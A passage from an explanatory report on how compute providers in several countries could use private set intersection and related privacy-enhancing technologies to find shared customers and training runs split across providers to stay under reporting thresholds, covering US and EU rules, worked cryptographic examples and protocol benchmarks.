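# Privacy-enhancing technologies for matching cloud customer records across borders without disclosure

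## What would states match, and why not simply exchange the records?

Developers train the largest AI models on many thousands of specialized chips, which many of them rent from cloud companies. A company that rents out large amounts of computing power, called a compute provider, knows who its customers are and how much computing each of them buys. A government overseeing AI may want this information. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) are methods that compute a result from data while limiting what anyone learns about the data. Banks and their regulators have tried them against money laundering, where the evidence is also spread across many institutions and countries. Compute providers might use PETs to learn which customers they share, and which of their computing jobs belong to a single training run, without showing one another their customer lists.

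Suppose governments want to know about every training run above 10^26 operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A company rents from one provider in the United States, one in France and one in Singapore, and runs 4 × 10^25 operations at each. Each job would occupy about 13,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, if the chips work at 40 percent of their peak speed. Together the three jobs come to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but each provider sees only a job of less than half the threshold and has nothing to report.

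Splitting a run in this way is called structuring, a term that Egan and Heim (2023) took from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Once US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to spread their money over several accounts and several days. Egan and Heim expected few computing customers to be near the threshold. They argued that developers prefer one large cluster of closely connected chips, and that most customers need either far less computing than the threshold or far more. That may well be right for customers with nothing to hide, but a published threshold gives other customers a reason to stay just below it.

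### What the records contain

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to place a know-your-customer duty on compute providers, modeled on the one that makes banks identify their clients. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It applied only to foreign customers of US infrastructure-as-a-service providers, which rent out servers and storage.

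| | Know-your-customer proposal, 2023 | Proposed US rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, board, tax number or equivalent | Legal name and all trading names, address, country of incorporation |
| Owners | Name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, government ID number | Names of the beneficial owners, up to the ultimate one |
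| Payment and access | Source of funds, where unclear | Card, account or wallet number; email; telephone; IP addresses with the time of each access |
| Job | Stated purpose and high-level pattern of use | Estimated operations, start and end dates, type of chip, protection of the trained model, security breaches in the past four years |

Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim used, a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it. A customer record contains details of the customer, its owners and its payments. A training-run report adds details of the job. Under the proposed rule, a provider would have had 15 days to send the Department such a report after learning of a large training run by a foreign customer. Foreign resellers, who buy computing power from a US provider and sell it on, would have reported to that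 provider, which would then have had to pass the report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction.

Providers already hold much of what the job report asks for. They bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on how providers could help regulate AI, they can work out from non-confidential information alone how much computing a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference (the use of a finished model). The paper gives providers four roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and enforcing the rules. Matching would use the records providers keep to help them verify what customers are doing.

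Egan and Heim were more cautious about how much a provider can see. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data, and inference can need as much computing power as training. They also noted that developers run trials and refinements around the final training run, so total use may be two to four times that of the final run alone. In the case above, a bill for 4 × 10^25 operations could then include as few as 10^25 for the final run. Whoever adds up the three bills has to decide whether the threshold applies to total use or only to the final run.

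The identity data are less consistent. In 2021 the Department asked what providers collect before they open an account and was told that no uniform set exists, though most ask for an email address and a means of payment. Two providers may therefore hold different details about the same customer.

### Which duties are in force in late 2026

No government appears to require compute providers to report training runs. The United States came closest in October 2023, when President Biden, in Executive Order 14110, told the Commerce Department to propose such a rule and set 10^26 operations as the trigger until the Department worked out its own. The interim trigger applied only if the developer trained the model on a cluster inside a single data center. This matters for structuring, because a run spread over three countries would arguably have fallen outside the trigger at any size.

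President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to a March 24 notice in the Federal Register (2026). The notice also lists Executive Order 13984, the 2021 order that is the basis for checking foreign customers' identities, and mentions no revocation of it. The 2024 proposal therefore still has a legal basis for its identity checks but has lost the order behind its training-run provisions. The Department seems to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025.

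The European Union's AI Act puts the reporting duty on developers, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks if training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations. The count is cumulative, so a developer that splits the run over several providers must still notify. Splitting the run does make a false or missing notice harder to catch, but the providers' records could serve as a check on what developers declare.

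The newest duties come from US export law. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security held that selling computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this view to a 2009 advisory opinion that the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A data center abroad could therefore rent advanced US chips to a Chinese company that had no right to buy them. The Bureau restricted this practice with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a license to ship such chips to any data center that it knows will supply significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers must examine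 their customers, including direct and indirect owners, and those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license. An earlier US rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, similarly requires the buyer to run know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a US regulatory measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100 chips, which would need about ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the revoked order did, but it measures how fast the rented chips can work and doesn't require anyone to report what the customer did with them. It also leaves some room for structuring,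 which means splitting rentals to stay under the threshold. The Bureau adds up capacity within one data center or across "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to operate as a unified whole. On that description, a company that rents 700 H100 chips from each of three unconnected providers would stay under the threshold at all three.

The new rule gives data centers in many countries a strong legal reason to know who ultimately owns their larger customers. Without records of that ownership, states would have little to match.

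### A shared customer and a divided run

Matching can mean two tasks. The first is to find customers that two providers share, such as a company that appears on both an American provider's list and a French provider's list. The inputs are names, registration numbers, owners and perhaps payment details, and the output is a list of the shared customers or just their number.

The other is to link the parts of one training run. This takes arithmetic as well. Write a₁(c), a₂(c) and a₃(c) for the operations that customer c bought from each of three providers in some period, and T for the threshold. The providers want to know for which customers

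a₁(c) + a₂(c) + a₃(c) > T

although each term alone is below T. Dates matter too, because jobs a year apart are unlikely to be parts of the same run.

Success at one task does not ensure success at the other. Many large companies rent from several clouds for ordinary commercial reasons, so a shared customer is weak evidence of a divided run. A company that wants to hide a divided run can order each part through a different shell company. The three lists then have no customer in common and could be linked only through the jobs themselves or the shell companies' owners.

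### Why the parties will not just swap lists

The first obstacle to the three providers sending one another their records, or sending them all to one government, is commercial. From a list of customers and order sizes, a competitor could learn whom to court and how much they spend. From the dates and scale of a training run, a rival developer could estimate roughly when to expect the next model. Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust law may also restrict such sharing between competitors. They thought this problem could be solved, because the US antitrust agencies had already stated that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. They asked the same agencies for guidance on computing.

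Foreign governments have further objections. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) described them while the US proposal was open for comment. A group of French AI experts had told President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could slow other countries' AI development. France had already seen a backlash against the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that makes it easier for American courts to obtain data on servers abroad. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US mass surveillance also still influence European opinion. Once Washington had a foreign customer's name, the proposal would have allowed the Commerce Secretary to bar US providers from serving that customer. Allison and Triolo expected other governments to be wary of this power because they could not see how Washington would make such decisions.

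Data protection law adds to the difficulty. When the Department asked for comments in 2021 on how a rule would affect data protection, some commenters wanted customers' data to be handled consistently with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The Department replied in the 2024 proposal that either such laws did not protect the information in question or an exemption applied. European privacy activists may disagree, and Allison and Triolo thought the activists might use the rule to attack the legal basis for data transfers between Europe and the United States.

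Exchanging the records also raises a security concern. The proposed training-run report includes the internet addresses from which the customer administers its account, its rules for protecting the trained model and its recent break-ins. A file of such reports from every large developer would help anyone who steals models choose targets.

Allison and Triolo suggested a way to avoid most of these problems. Developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed criteria. US cloud companies would confirm that a developer had filed its notice, without routinely passing details of foreign training runs to Washington. This looks sensible for developers who obey the rules, and it needs no cryptography.

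It does not help with the company in the example. That company does not intend to declare its run, and no provider has a job above the threshold to ask about, so governments have nothing to select. To find the run, they would have to exchange records of jobs below the threshold. The further below it they go, the closer they come to exchanging whole customer lists, which they refused to do. PETs are of interest because of this gap. Allison and Triolo said that any global framework for tracking who trains the most advanced models would have to accommodate China. A matching system eventually would too, and some of its parties would then regard one another as adversaries.

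### The trusted clerk and its substitutes

If every provider and every government completely trusted one clerk, each provider could privately give the clerk its full customer list. The clerk would compare the lists, announce the answer to the agreed question and destroy the lists. If the question were "which customers exceed 10^26 operations in total but not at any single provider?", everyone would learn the names of any such customers and nothing else.

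Cryptographers define security by comparison with this clerk. A protocol is secure if the first provider could have produced, from its own list and the clerk's answer alone, a convincing imitation of every message it receives during the protocol. The provider then learns nothing from the messages beyond what its list and the answer already reveal. The definition does not limit what the answer itself reveals. A provider told that one of its customers is shared learns that the customer also rents elsewhere.

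No such clerk exists, and each PET is an attempt to do without one.

Private set intersection (PSI) lets the parties find the customers they share. They scramble their entries with secret keys so that equal entries become equal codes, then compare the codes. They learn which entries their lists have in common and usually nothing about the other entries except the length of the lists.

PSI is a special case of secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let parties compute any agreed function of their inputs and learn only its output. In one common version, each provider splits its figure into random-looking shares and distributes them among the participants. Each participant adds up the shares it receives, and combining these sums reveals only the total.

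Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stay encrypted. Providers send in encrypted figures, a computer without the key adds them, and the key holder decrypts the sum. The key holder could also decrypt the individual figures if it got access to them, so the protection depends heavily on who holds the key.

A trusted execution environment matches the records inside a sealed area of a processor, which runs known code on data the machine's owner is not meant to see. Providers can check which code is running before they send anything, but they still have to trust the company that made the chip.

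Federated analytics leaves the records where they are. Each provider analyzes its own data and sends only summaries or model updates to a coordinator, which combines them. On its own, this is a rather weak replacement for the clerk, because the coordinator can sometimes infer a good deal from what it receives. Designers therefore often add one of the encrypted methods.

Differential privacy adds measured random noise to what the clerk announces, so that the result barely depends on any one record. This works well for a statistic, such as the number of customers who rent from more than one provider. It cannot be used to identify the company in the example, because a result that identifies one customer depends entirely on that customer's record.

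How well any of these techniques protects the lists depends on how the participants behave. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. An American provider, for example, might run the software correctly but search the messages for clues about its French competitor's customers. Malicious parties may break the protocol by sending malformed messages, or by dropping out after they get the answer but before the others do. Protecting against them takes more computing and communication, because each participant has to prove that it carried out its steps properly. Providers in allied countries, bound by contracts and open to audit, might reasonably settle for semi-honest security, but the United States and China probably would not.

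Even the stronger protection does not stop a provider from submitting a false list. To learn which companies are other providers' customers, a provider could list 500 companies it has never served. It would still be following every step of the protocol, and the perfectly trusted clerk would have accepted that list too.

### Who has proposed this for computing power

The literature on AI governance has mentioned the idea since at least 2023, but only in passing. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information so that they could spot customers who spread their purchases across providers, and in one sentence they suggested that private set intersection could support this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) also mentions privacy-preserving methods.

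The Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to proposing an institution for this kind of sharing. Under its 2024 proposal, a provider that ran a program against abuse of its services could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. Membership in a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics" would count in the provider's favor. Members could first try out methods in a test environment run by industry or the federal government, and the consortium would lend tools and expertise to smaller providers. Exempt providers would still have had to report training runs.

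None of these three proposals contains a worked-out design for matching cloud customers. A design would have to specify which fields the providers enter, how they treat near matches, who acts as matching operator (the body that runs the match or receives its result) and what that body may do with a name. The Bureau left all of this to the consortium, which was meant to detect hacking and would have consisted of US providers and the foreign resellers of their services. The French and Singaporean providers in the example could not have joined unless they resold American computing power.

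## How does private set intersection find a customer that two providers share?

The American and French providers in the example could try to compare their lists without a special protocol. Each would run its customers' names through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code that nobody can turn back into the text. Identical names produce identical codes, so the providers could exchange codes and look for matches.

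This fails because the recipient can guess the names behind the codes without reversing them. Trieu (2025) used this method as an example of an insecure protocol in *Implementing PSI*, a talk for the US standards agency NIST. In what cryptographers call a dictionary attack, the recipient hashes every plausible name and checks which of the resulting codes are on the list it received. The dictionary is short for compute providers, because perhaps a few thousand companies in the world could pay for a job of 4 × 10^25 operations, and many of them are well known. The French provider could hash all their names in a fraction of a second and recover almost the whole American list.

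Mixing a secret password into every name before hashing would keep outsiders from testing guesses, but it would not protect the providers from each other, because both need the same password for equal names to give equal codes. A hash function designed to take a full second per name would not stop them either, because the French provider could still test a few thousand candidates in about an hour.

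Many published PSI protocols use a more refined shortcut with a similar weakness. They encode each list as a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions assign each customer to several positions in the row, and the provider sets the bits there to 1. The parties combine their rows under encryption and check whether a customer's bits are 1 in both. Occasionally other customers have set the same bits, which produces a false match.

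*On the Insecurity of Bloom Filter-Based Private Set Intersections* (Vos, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) showed that these false matches, which cryptographers had treated as a small loss of accuracy, also leak information, because a false match can occur only if the other list contains entries that fill the right positions. It describes a practical attack in which a participant learns whether a particular entry is on a victim's list by choosing its own entries and otherwise following the protocol. Larger filters make false matches negligibly rare, but the method then loses its speed advantage.

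### Scrambling every name twice

The classic remedy uses the mathematics of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line. The American provider, A, and the French provider, B, each pick a secret exponent and raise their own hashed names to that power. Real systems use enormous numbers, but the method also works with small ones if both providers calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

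Suppose A's two customers hash to 2 and 3, and B's two customers hash to 3 and 13. The customer with the hash 3 is on both lists, though neither provider knows this yet. A's secret exponent is 3 and B's is 5.

1. A computes 2³ = 8 and 3³ = 27, which leaves 4. It sends B the numbers 8 and 4.
2. B raises both to its own power. 8⁵ leaves 16 and 4⁵ leaves 12. B returns 16 and 12 in the order in which it received the originals.
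3. B also scrambles its own list. 3⁵ leaves 13 and 13⁵ leaves 4. It sends A the numbers 13 and 4.
4. A raises these to its own power. 13³ leaves 12 and 4³ leaves 18.
5. A compares 16 and 12 with 12 and 18. The number 12 occurs in both pairs, and A knows that its own 12 came from the customer with the hash 3.

The method works because the order of the exponents does not matter. For a name with hash h and secret exponents a and b,

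(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ = hᵃᵇ

so a shared customer ends up as the same number whichever provider scrambled it first. Numbers that only one provider has scrambled are not comparable. In the example, A and B both send a 4, but A's 4 stands for the shared customer and B's 4 for a different one.

After step 5, only A knows the answer. If A also sends back 12 and 18 in order, B learns it too, but a dishonest A could stop before sending them. If B shuffled its reply in step 2, A would still see that one number occurs in both pairs but could not tell which of its customers it belongs to. The protocol would then count shared customers without identifying them.

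The dictionary attack no longer works. B can guess that A serves a certain company and hash that company's name, but to test the guess it would have to raise the hash to A's exponent, which it does not know. In the toy example B could try every exponent, since only 11 give different results. Real systems use groups of about 2^256 elements, usually points on an elliptic curve, so trying every exponent is infeasible.

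Their security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that someone who sees a number g, gᵃ and gᵇ cannot feasibly tell gᵃᵇ from a random element of the group. If the assumption is true and the hash function behaves like a random one, A's scrambled names look like random numbers to anyone without A's exponent. A large quantum computer would break the assumption.

The example shows why the condition on the hash function is needed. The hash of A's other customer, 2, is the seventh power of the shared customer's hash, 3, because 3⁷ leaves 2 when divided by 23. Once B knows that A turns 3 into 4, it can compute 4⁷, which leaves 8 when divided by 23. B recognizes the 8 that A sent in step 1 and learns that A also serves the customer with the hash 2. A proper hash function spreads names over the group so that nobody knows such a relation between any two hashes.

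### Oblivious functions and key-value stores

Raising numbers to secret powers is one way to build an oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function turns an input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. In the oblivious version, one party holds the key and learns nothing about the input, while the other supplies the input and learns the output but not the key. To use this for PSI, A holds the key, B obtains the outputs for its own customers, A sends the outputs for A's customers, and B compares the two sets. B can evaluate the function only with A's help, so it can test no more names than it enters in the protocol.

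Exponentiation is fairly slow, and the Diffie–Hellman protocol needs several for every customer. Newer protocols use such operations only in a short setup step, then process the lists with hashing and bit operations. *Just-in-Time-OPRFs and a Modular Framework for Fast Private Set Intersection* (Bellare, Ranjan and Riepel, 2026) presents a single framework, built on a variant of the oblivious pseudorandom function, that yields protocols in both main families of fast PSI.

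Many of the fast protocols also need an oblivious key-value store, a compact file that holds a value for each name on a list. Looking up a name on the list returns its stored value, and looking up any other name returns a random-looking number. If the stored values are random, the file does not reveal which names are on the list.

The simplest such store is a polynomial. Suppose A wants to store the random value 7 for the customer with hash 2 and the random value 1 for the customer with hash 3. Modulo 23, the line 17x + 19 passes through both points, (2, 7) and (3, 1). A sends B the coefficients, 17 and 19. B looks up its customer with hash 3 and gets 1, then looks up its customer with hash 13 and gets 10. B cannot tell that A stored the 1 but not the 10. Longer lists need polynomials of higher degree, which are slow to compute, so practical systems use faster constructions, such as the one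 in *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (Raghuraman and Rindal, 2022).

*Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines such a store with oblivious transfer. In an oblivious transfer, B prepares two random strings and A receives one, without B learning which one or A learning the other. For lists of a million entries, the providers do this 80 times. B then derives two 80-bit codes for each of its customers, one from the first strings of all the pairs and one from the second strings. It stores the difference between the two codes under the customer's name and sends A the store.

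A holds a mixture of first and second strings, so it can derive only a mixed code for each of its customers. The difference in the store lets it correct every position where it holds a second string. For a shared customer, this gives A exactly B's first code. For any other customer, the store returns noise, so the correction produces a useless number. A sends B hashes of all its corrected codes, and B looks among them for hashes of its own first codes.

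Ling and colleagues also built a version that withstands malicious parties and is almost as efficient. It is still hard to stop a malicious B entirely from packing more names into its store than the agreed length of its list allows, which lets it test extra guesses. To make this harder, A sends B a fresh random number that B needs for its codes, so B can't prepare the extra names in advance. Ling and colleagues thought the additional time limit suggested by other researchers was unworkable, because any realistic limit would be longer than the protocol takes. The weakness probably matters little for compute providers, because a provider that wants to test a few thousand names can put them on its list.

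### More than two providers, and an operator in the middle

Most PSI protocols for several parties find the entries that are on every list. The providers often do this by distributing random shares, which are numbers that add up to zero for each customer. A provider receives the correct share only if it has that customer on its own list, so if any provider lacks the customer, the sum is random.

Ling and colleagues extended their protocol to reveal only the number of shared entries, or only the sum of figures attached to them. Two governments could use this to learn how much computing their providers' shared customers buy in total, but not whether any single customer exceeds a threshold. These versions keep the list of matches encrypted and pass it to a general secure computation. They protect only against semi-honest parties. According to Ling and colleagues, the only known version that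 protects against malicious parties is nearly 20 times slower than an earlier semi-honest one.

In delegated PSI, a third party without a list of its own does the comparison. In some protocols, this party supplies only computing power and learns nothing. In others, only this party receives the result, which suits a matching operator such as an international body that providers trust to handle matches but not to hold their customer lists.

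Labelled PSI attaches a piece of data, called a label, to each entry and releases it only on a match. The label is often a decryption key. A provider could encrypt each customer's training-run report and hand over all the encrypted reports at once, and the recipient could open only those of shared customers.

### LetheLink

*Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes LetheLink, which the paper says is the first program to combine delegation and labels for several parties. The team developed it with an unnamed government institution that collects, links and pseudonymizes data on citizens, including tax and health records. A researcher might ask this institution, for example, whether people born since 1990 who earn more than €50,000 and run a business on the side have enough insurance against certain occupational diseases.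 Once a scientific board has approved the question, the separate organizations that hold the tax, employment and insurance records send them to the institution, which links them and removes the identifiers. The institution therefore sees far more personal data than the researcher needs, and it wanted to reduce that risk.

It set these requirements for a replacement:

- Only the institution, in the role of data collector, learns anything. The data providers do not even learn how many records match or how large the other databases are.
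- Records outside the intersection stay with their providers.
- The collector receives the data attached to matching records, but under pseudonyms.
- The system handles at least a million records from each of several providers.

The institution also hoped for two optional features. The first would prevent the collector from reading any attached data until a minimum number of matches was reached. The second would make it possible to recover the real identity under strict legal conditions, for instance for law enforcement.

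A matching operator for cloud records would want much the same. The attached data would be training-run reports, and the operator could look at a shared customer's reports before anyone decided whether to reveal the customer's name. Applied to cloud records, LetheLink works as follows.

1. For each customer on its list, every provider draws a random number as its share of that customer's pseudonym. It also draws a random key, encrypts the customer's report with it, and splits the key into pieces, one for each provider including itself.
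2. Every provider sends each of the others a key-value store. A lookup under a customer's name returns the sender's pseudonym share in disguised form, together with one piece of the sender's key.
3. Every provider looks up its own customers in all the stores it has received and combines the shares it finds with its own. It sends the results to the operator, along with the key pieces and its encrypted reports.
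4. The operator removes the disguise. If all the providers listed a customer, they have all arrived at the same pseudonym, and the operator can put the key pieces together and open the reports. If one provider did not list the customer, its store gave the others noise, so their results do not agree and the reports stay closed.

The disguise keeps the providers from seeing the common pseudonym themselves. Without it, two of them could compare results and find out which customers all the providers share.

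Verslype and colleagues were inconsistent about how honest the operator has to be. Their abstract allows for a "possibly malicious" operator, but their conclusion assumes a semi-honest one. They also announced a proof for a semi-honest operator and then gave one for a malicious operator. That proof does establish secrecy against a malicious operator. The operator never sends messages to the providers, so it cannot trick them with a false one, and everything it receives could have been fabricated from the permitted result alone. But the proof does not guarantee that the operator reports the result honestly, so a malicious operator could still conceal a match or invent one.

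Any number of providers may collude with one another, as long as they follow the protocol. But the operator must not collude with any provider, and this is a serious condition for compute providers. Suppose the French provider conspires with the operator and fills its store with the names of all plausible customers. Whenever the American provider looks up one of its customers in that store, it finds the key piece filed under that name and passes it on to the operator. The French provider recognizes the piece, so both it and the operator know that the American provider serves that company. This is the same dictionary attack as before, and it would work again because the list of candidates is short.

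In tests on rented cloud servers with 32 virtual processor cores each, three data providers needed 10 seconds over a local network with about a million records each, and 312 seconds with 16.8 million each. On a slower connection, meant to resemble one between distant sites, the times were 14 and 386 seconds. Attaching 256 bytes of data to each record added 7 seconds per million records on the local network and 20 seconds on the slower one. These figures exclude the time needed to start the program and connect the parties.

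LetheLink's main limitation for this purpose is that it returns only records held by every party. The company in the example rents from all three providers, so it would appear in the result. If a fourth provider that does not serve the company joined the system, the company would no longer appear. The operator could run the protocol separately for each pair of providers, which would take 45 runs for ten providers. The optional minimum number of matches is also unsuitable, because Verslype and colleagues expected it to be about 1,000, while governments looking for a divided training run may be looking for a single customer.

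### Customers of at least two providers

Network security specialists face a similar problem. An internet address that contacts several unrelated institutions within an hour often belongs to an attacker, but no institution wants to publish its full connection log. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses data from CANARIE, which supplies internet access to Canadian universities and research institutions. The more than 100 institutions in CANARIE's detection program currently send it their logs unencrypted. The paper's protocol finds the addresses that appear in the logs of at least t institutions, where the participants choose t.

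The protocol relies on Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number in a polynomial so that t points are enough to recover it and fewer reveal nothing. For t = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. The hidden number is always zero, and the participants derive the line's slope from the entry itself and a shared secret key. Suppose a customer's name gives the slope 7, working modulo 23. Provider 1 sends the operator 7 × 1 = 7, and provider 3, which has the same customer, sends 7 × 3 = 21. The line through these two points passes through zero, so the operator knows that they belong to the same customer. If provider 2 sends 10 for a different customer, the line through its point and provider 1's point does not pass through zero.

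The operator learns which providers share an entry but not what the entry is. Each provider learns which of its own entries are shared but not with whom. This would suit cloud records because the operator could ask the two providers for their training-run reports on the entry without either provider learning which competitor also serves the customer.

The operator does not know which points belong together, and trying every combination would take far too long for large lists. Arpaci and colleagues therefore had each participant sort its points into 20 tables, using a keyed hash of each entry to choose the point's position. The operator then compares only points in the same position, and the probability of missing a given shared entry is below 2^-40.

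A threshold of two simplifies the method further, because each point is the slope multiplied by the provider's number. The operator can divide by that number to recover the slope, which is a keyed hash of the name. Finding customers of at least two providers therefore amounts to hashing the names with a password that the providers know and the operator does not. The shortcut that fails between two providers works with an operator in the middle, provided that no provider gives the operator the password or obtains the codes.

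Arpaci and colleagues offered a second version for participants who cannot rely on this, in which several key holders each keep one part of the key. A participant disguises its entry with a random exponent and sends it to all of them. Each key holder raises the disguised entry to its own secret power, and the participant combines the results and removes the disguise. Nobody can test a guess without the help of every key holder, and the protocol stays secure if at least one of them does not collude with the operator. The American, French and Singaporean governments could each hold one part. The participants' work takes about ten times as long as in the simpler version.

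Arpaci and colleagues tested the simpler version on a week of real logs from 54 institutions, hour by hour, with a threshold of three. In an average hour, 33 institutions took part, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. On a server with 80 processor cores, the operator needed 170 seconds on average to find the matches and 438 seconds in the slowest hour, both well within the hour available.

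*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) presents protocols intended for anti-money-laundering work and digital forensics, where investigators need to know who holds the evidence. One participant, the leader, learns which of its own entries are on at least t lists and who else has them. A customer shared by two other providers but unknown to the leader stays hidden, so each provider would have to take a turn as leader.

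Yang and colleagues designed a fast version and a more secure one. The fast version is secure against at most t − 2 colluding participants, where t is the threshold. With a threshold of two, it offers no protection against collusion, so compute providers would need the more secure version, which withstands collusion among all but one of the participants. Both versions assume that everyone follows the protocol.

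### Speed is not the obstacle

The timings below come from different computers and are for different problems, so they are only roughly comparable. All are for semi-honest parties on a local network or a single machine. The timings for Arpaci and colleagues cover only the operator's search.

| Protocol | Participants × entries on each list | Entries it finds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 2 × 65,536 | On both lists | 0.02 seconds |
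| | 2 × 1.05 million | On both lists | 0.74 seconds |
| | 2 × 16.8 million | On both lists | 14.4 seconds |
| Verslype and colleagues | 3 × 1.05 million | On all lists | 10 seconds |
| | 7 × 1.05 million | On all lists | 26 seconds |
| | 3 × 16.8 million | On all lists | 312 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues, fast version | 10 × 128 | On at least 5 lists | 0.86 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues, more secure version | 10 × 128 | On at least 5 lists | 6.0 seconds |
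| Arpaci and colleagues | 33 × up to 144,000 (average hour) | On at least 3 lists | 170 seconds |

Ling and colleagues seem to hold the current speed record for two parties, which they set on an ordinary laptop. Their semi-honest protocol took 0.74 seconds for a million entries, and adding protection against malicious parties raised that only to 0.76 seconds. In 2021, Rindal and Schoppmann's *VOLE-PSI* reported 6.2 seconds for the same number of entries and the same protection, though on different hardware. Over long distances, the connection matters more than the processor. The semi-honest protocol took 3.3 seconds for a million entries at 100 megabits per second, a modest speed for a cloud company, and 26 seconds at 10 megabits per second.

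Lists of large cloud customers are far shorter than these test sets. A provider probably has at most a few thousand customers that rent a thousand or more advanced chips. According to Ling and colleagues, even the Diffie–Hellman method now handles a million entries in tens of seconds, so a thousand entries should take tens of milliseconds. Trieu recommended such methods for small lists. In a comparison of protocols for 256 entries, they typically took a few hundred milliseconds and sent tens of kilobytes. One variant replaces the hash function with a polynomial, which reduces the traffic from three numbers per customer to about two.

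Providers can therefore choose a protocol for its security. They could add protection against malicious parties, divide a key among several governments, or use the more secure version by Yang and colleagues, and still repeat the match every day. They could also lower the size threshold for listing customers, since matching several million customers would take seconds or minutes. That would help against a company that splits its run into many small orders, but it would also include many more ordinary customers.

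All these protocols find only identical entries. If one provider lists a customer as "Example AI Ltd" and another as "Example AI Limited", the two names hash to unrelated numbers and the protocols miss the match.

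## What happens when the same customer appears under different names?

Providers can avoid some missed matches by cleaning their lists before they run exact PSI. If they agree to write every name in lower case and drop punctuation and legal forms, "Example AI Ltd" and "Example AI Limited" both become "example ai". Each provider cleans its own list, so this step reveals nothing. But cleaning can't resolve every difference between the names a company uses, and cryptography can deal with only some of the differences that remain.

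Spelling differences are the easiest to deal with. A Russian company called Юпитер may be "Yupiter" on the American provider's list and "Jupiter" on the French one, and staff also mistype names. The entries still resemble each other, so a protocol that measures resemblance can match them.

Two providers may also hold different identifiers for one legal entity. Suppose the American provider has a trading name and a tax number, while the French provider has the registered name and a company registration number. If the two records contain no similar details, no protocol can link them from the lists alone. The providers need a field in common, or a register that connects the two sets of details.

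Finally, a company may buy through subsidiaries, shell companies or resellers, and matching customers' names then correctly finds nothing. A common owner connects the purchases or, if they were made through a reseller, the end customer does. Cryptography can match owners as easily as customers, but only if the providers have recorded them.

### Comparing names by letter pairs

Record linkage means finding the records in different databases that belong to the same person or company. Privacy-preserving record linkage does this without showing the names, and medical researchers often use it to combine patient data. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) proposes it as the first step of any encrypted analysis across banks and the government agencies that receive their reports.

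The usual method splits each name into pairs of neighboring letters. "Yupiter" becomes yu, up, pi, it, te and er, and "Jupiter" becomes ju, up, pi, it, te and er. The names have five pairs in common. A common measure of similarity, the Dice coefficient, is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names:

2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83

To hide the letters, each provider encodes every name in a separate Bloom filter, whereas the PSI protocols that Vos and colleagues attacked put a whole list into one filter. In a simple example, the filter is a row of 20 bits, numbered 0 to 19. The hash function numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiplies the first letter of a pair by 3, adds the second and keeps the remainder after dividing by 20. For yu, this gives 3 × 25 + 21 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the provider sets bit 16 to 1.

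- "Yupiter" sets bits 5, 7, 13, 16, 17 and 19.
- "Jupiter" sets bits 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

Five of the six bits match, so a matching operator that sees only the filters gets the same score of 0.83. Real systems set several bits for each pair, using hash functions with a secret key that the providers share and the operator lacks. MainSEL, a program for linking medical records, uses 500 bits and 15 hash functions, according to *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026).

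Someone has to choose the score above which two names count as a match, and this is hard for company names. The scores below ignore spaces and capitals.

| Names | Letter pairs | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yupiter, Jupiter | 6 and 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Example AI Ltd, Example AI Limited | 11 and 15 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Example AI Ltd, Sample AI Ltd | 11 and 10 | 9 | 0.86 |

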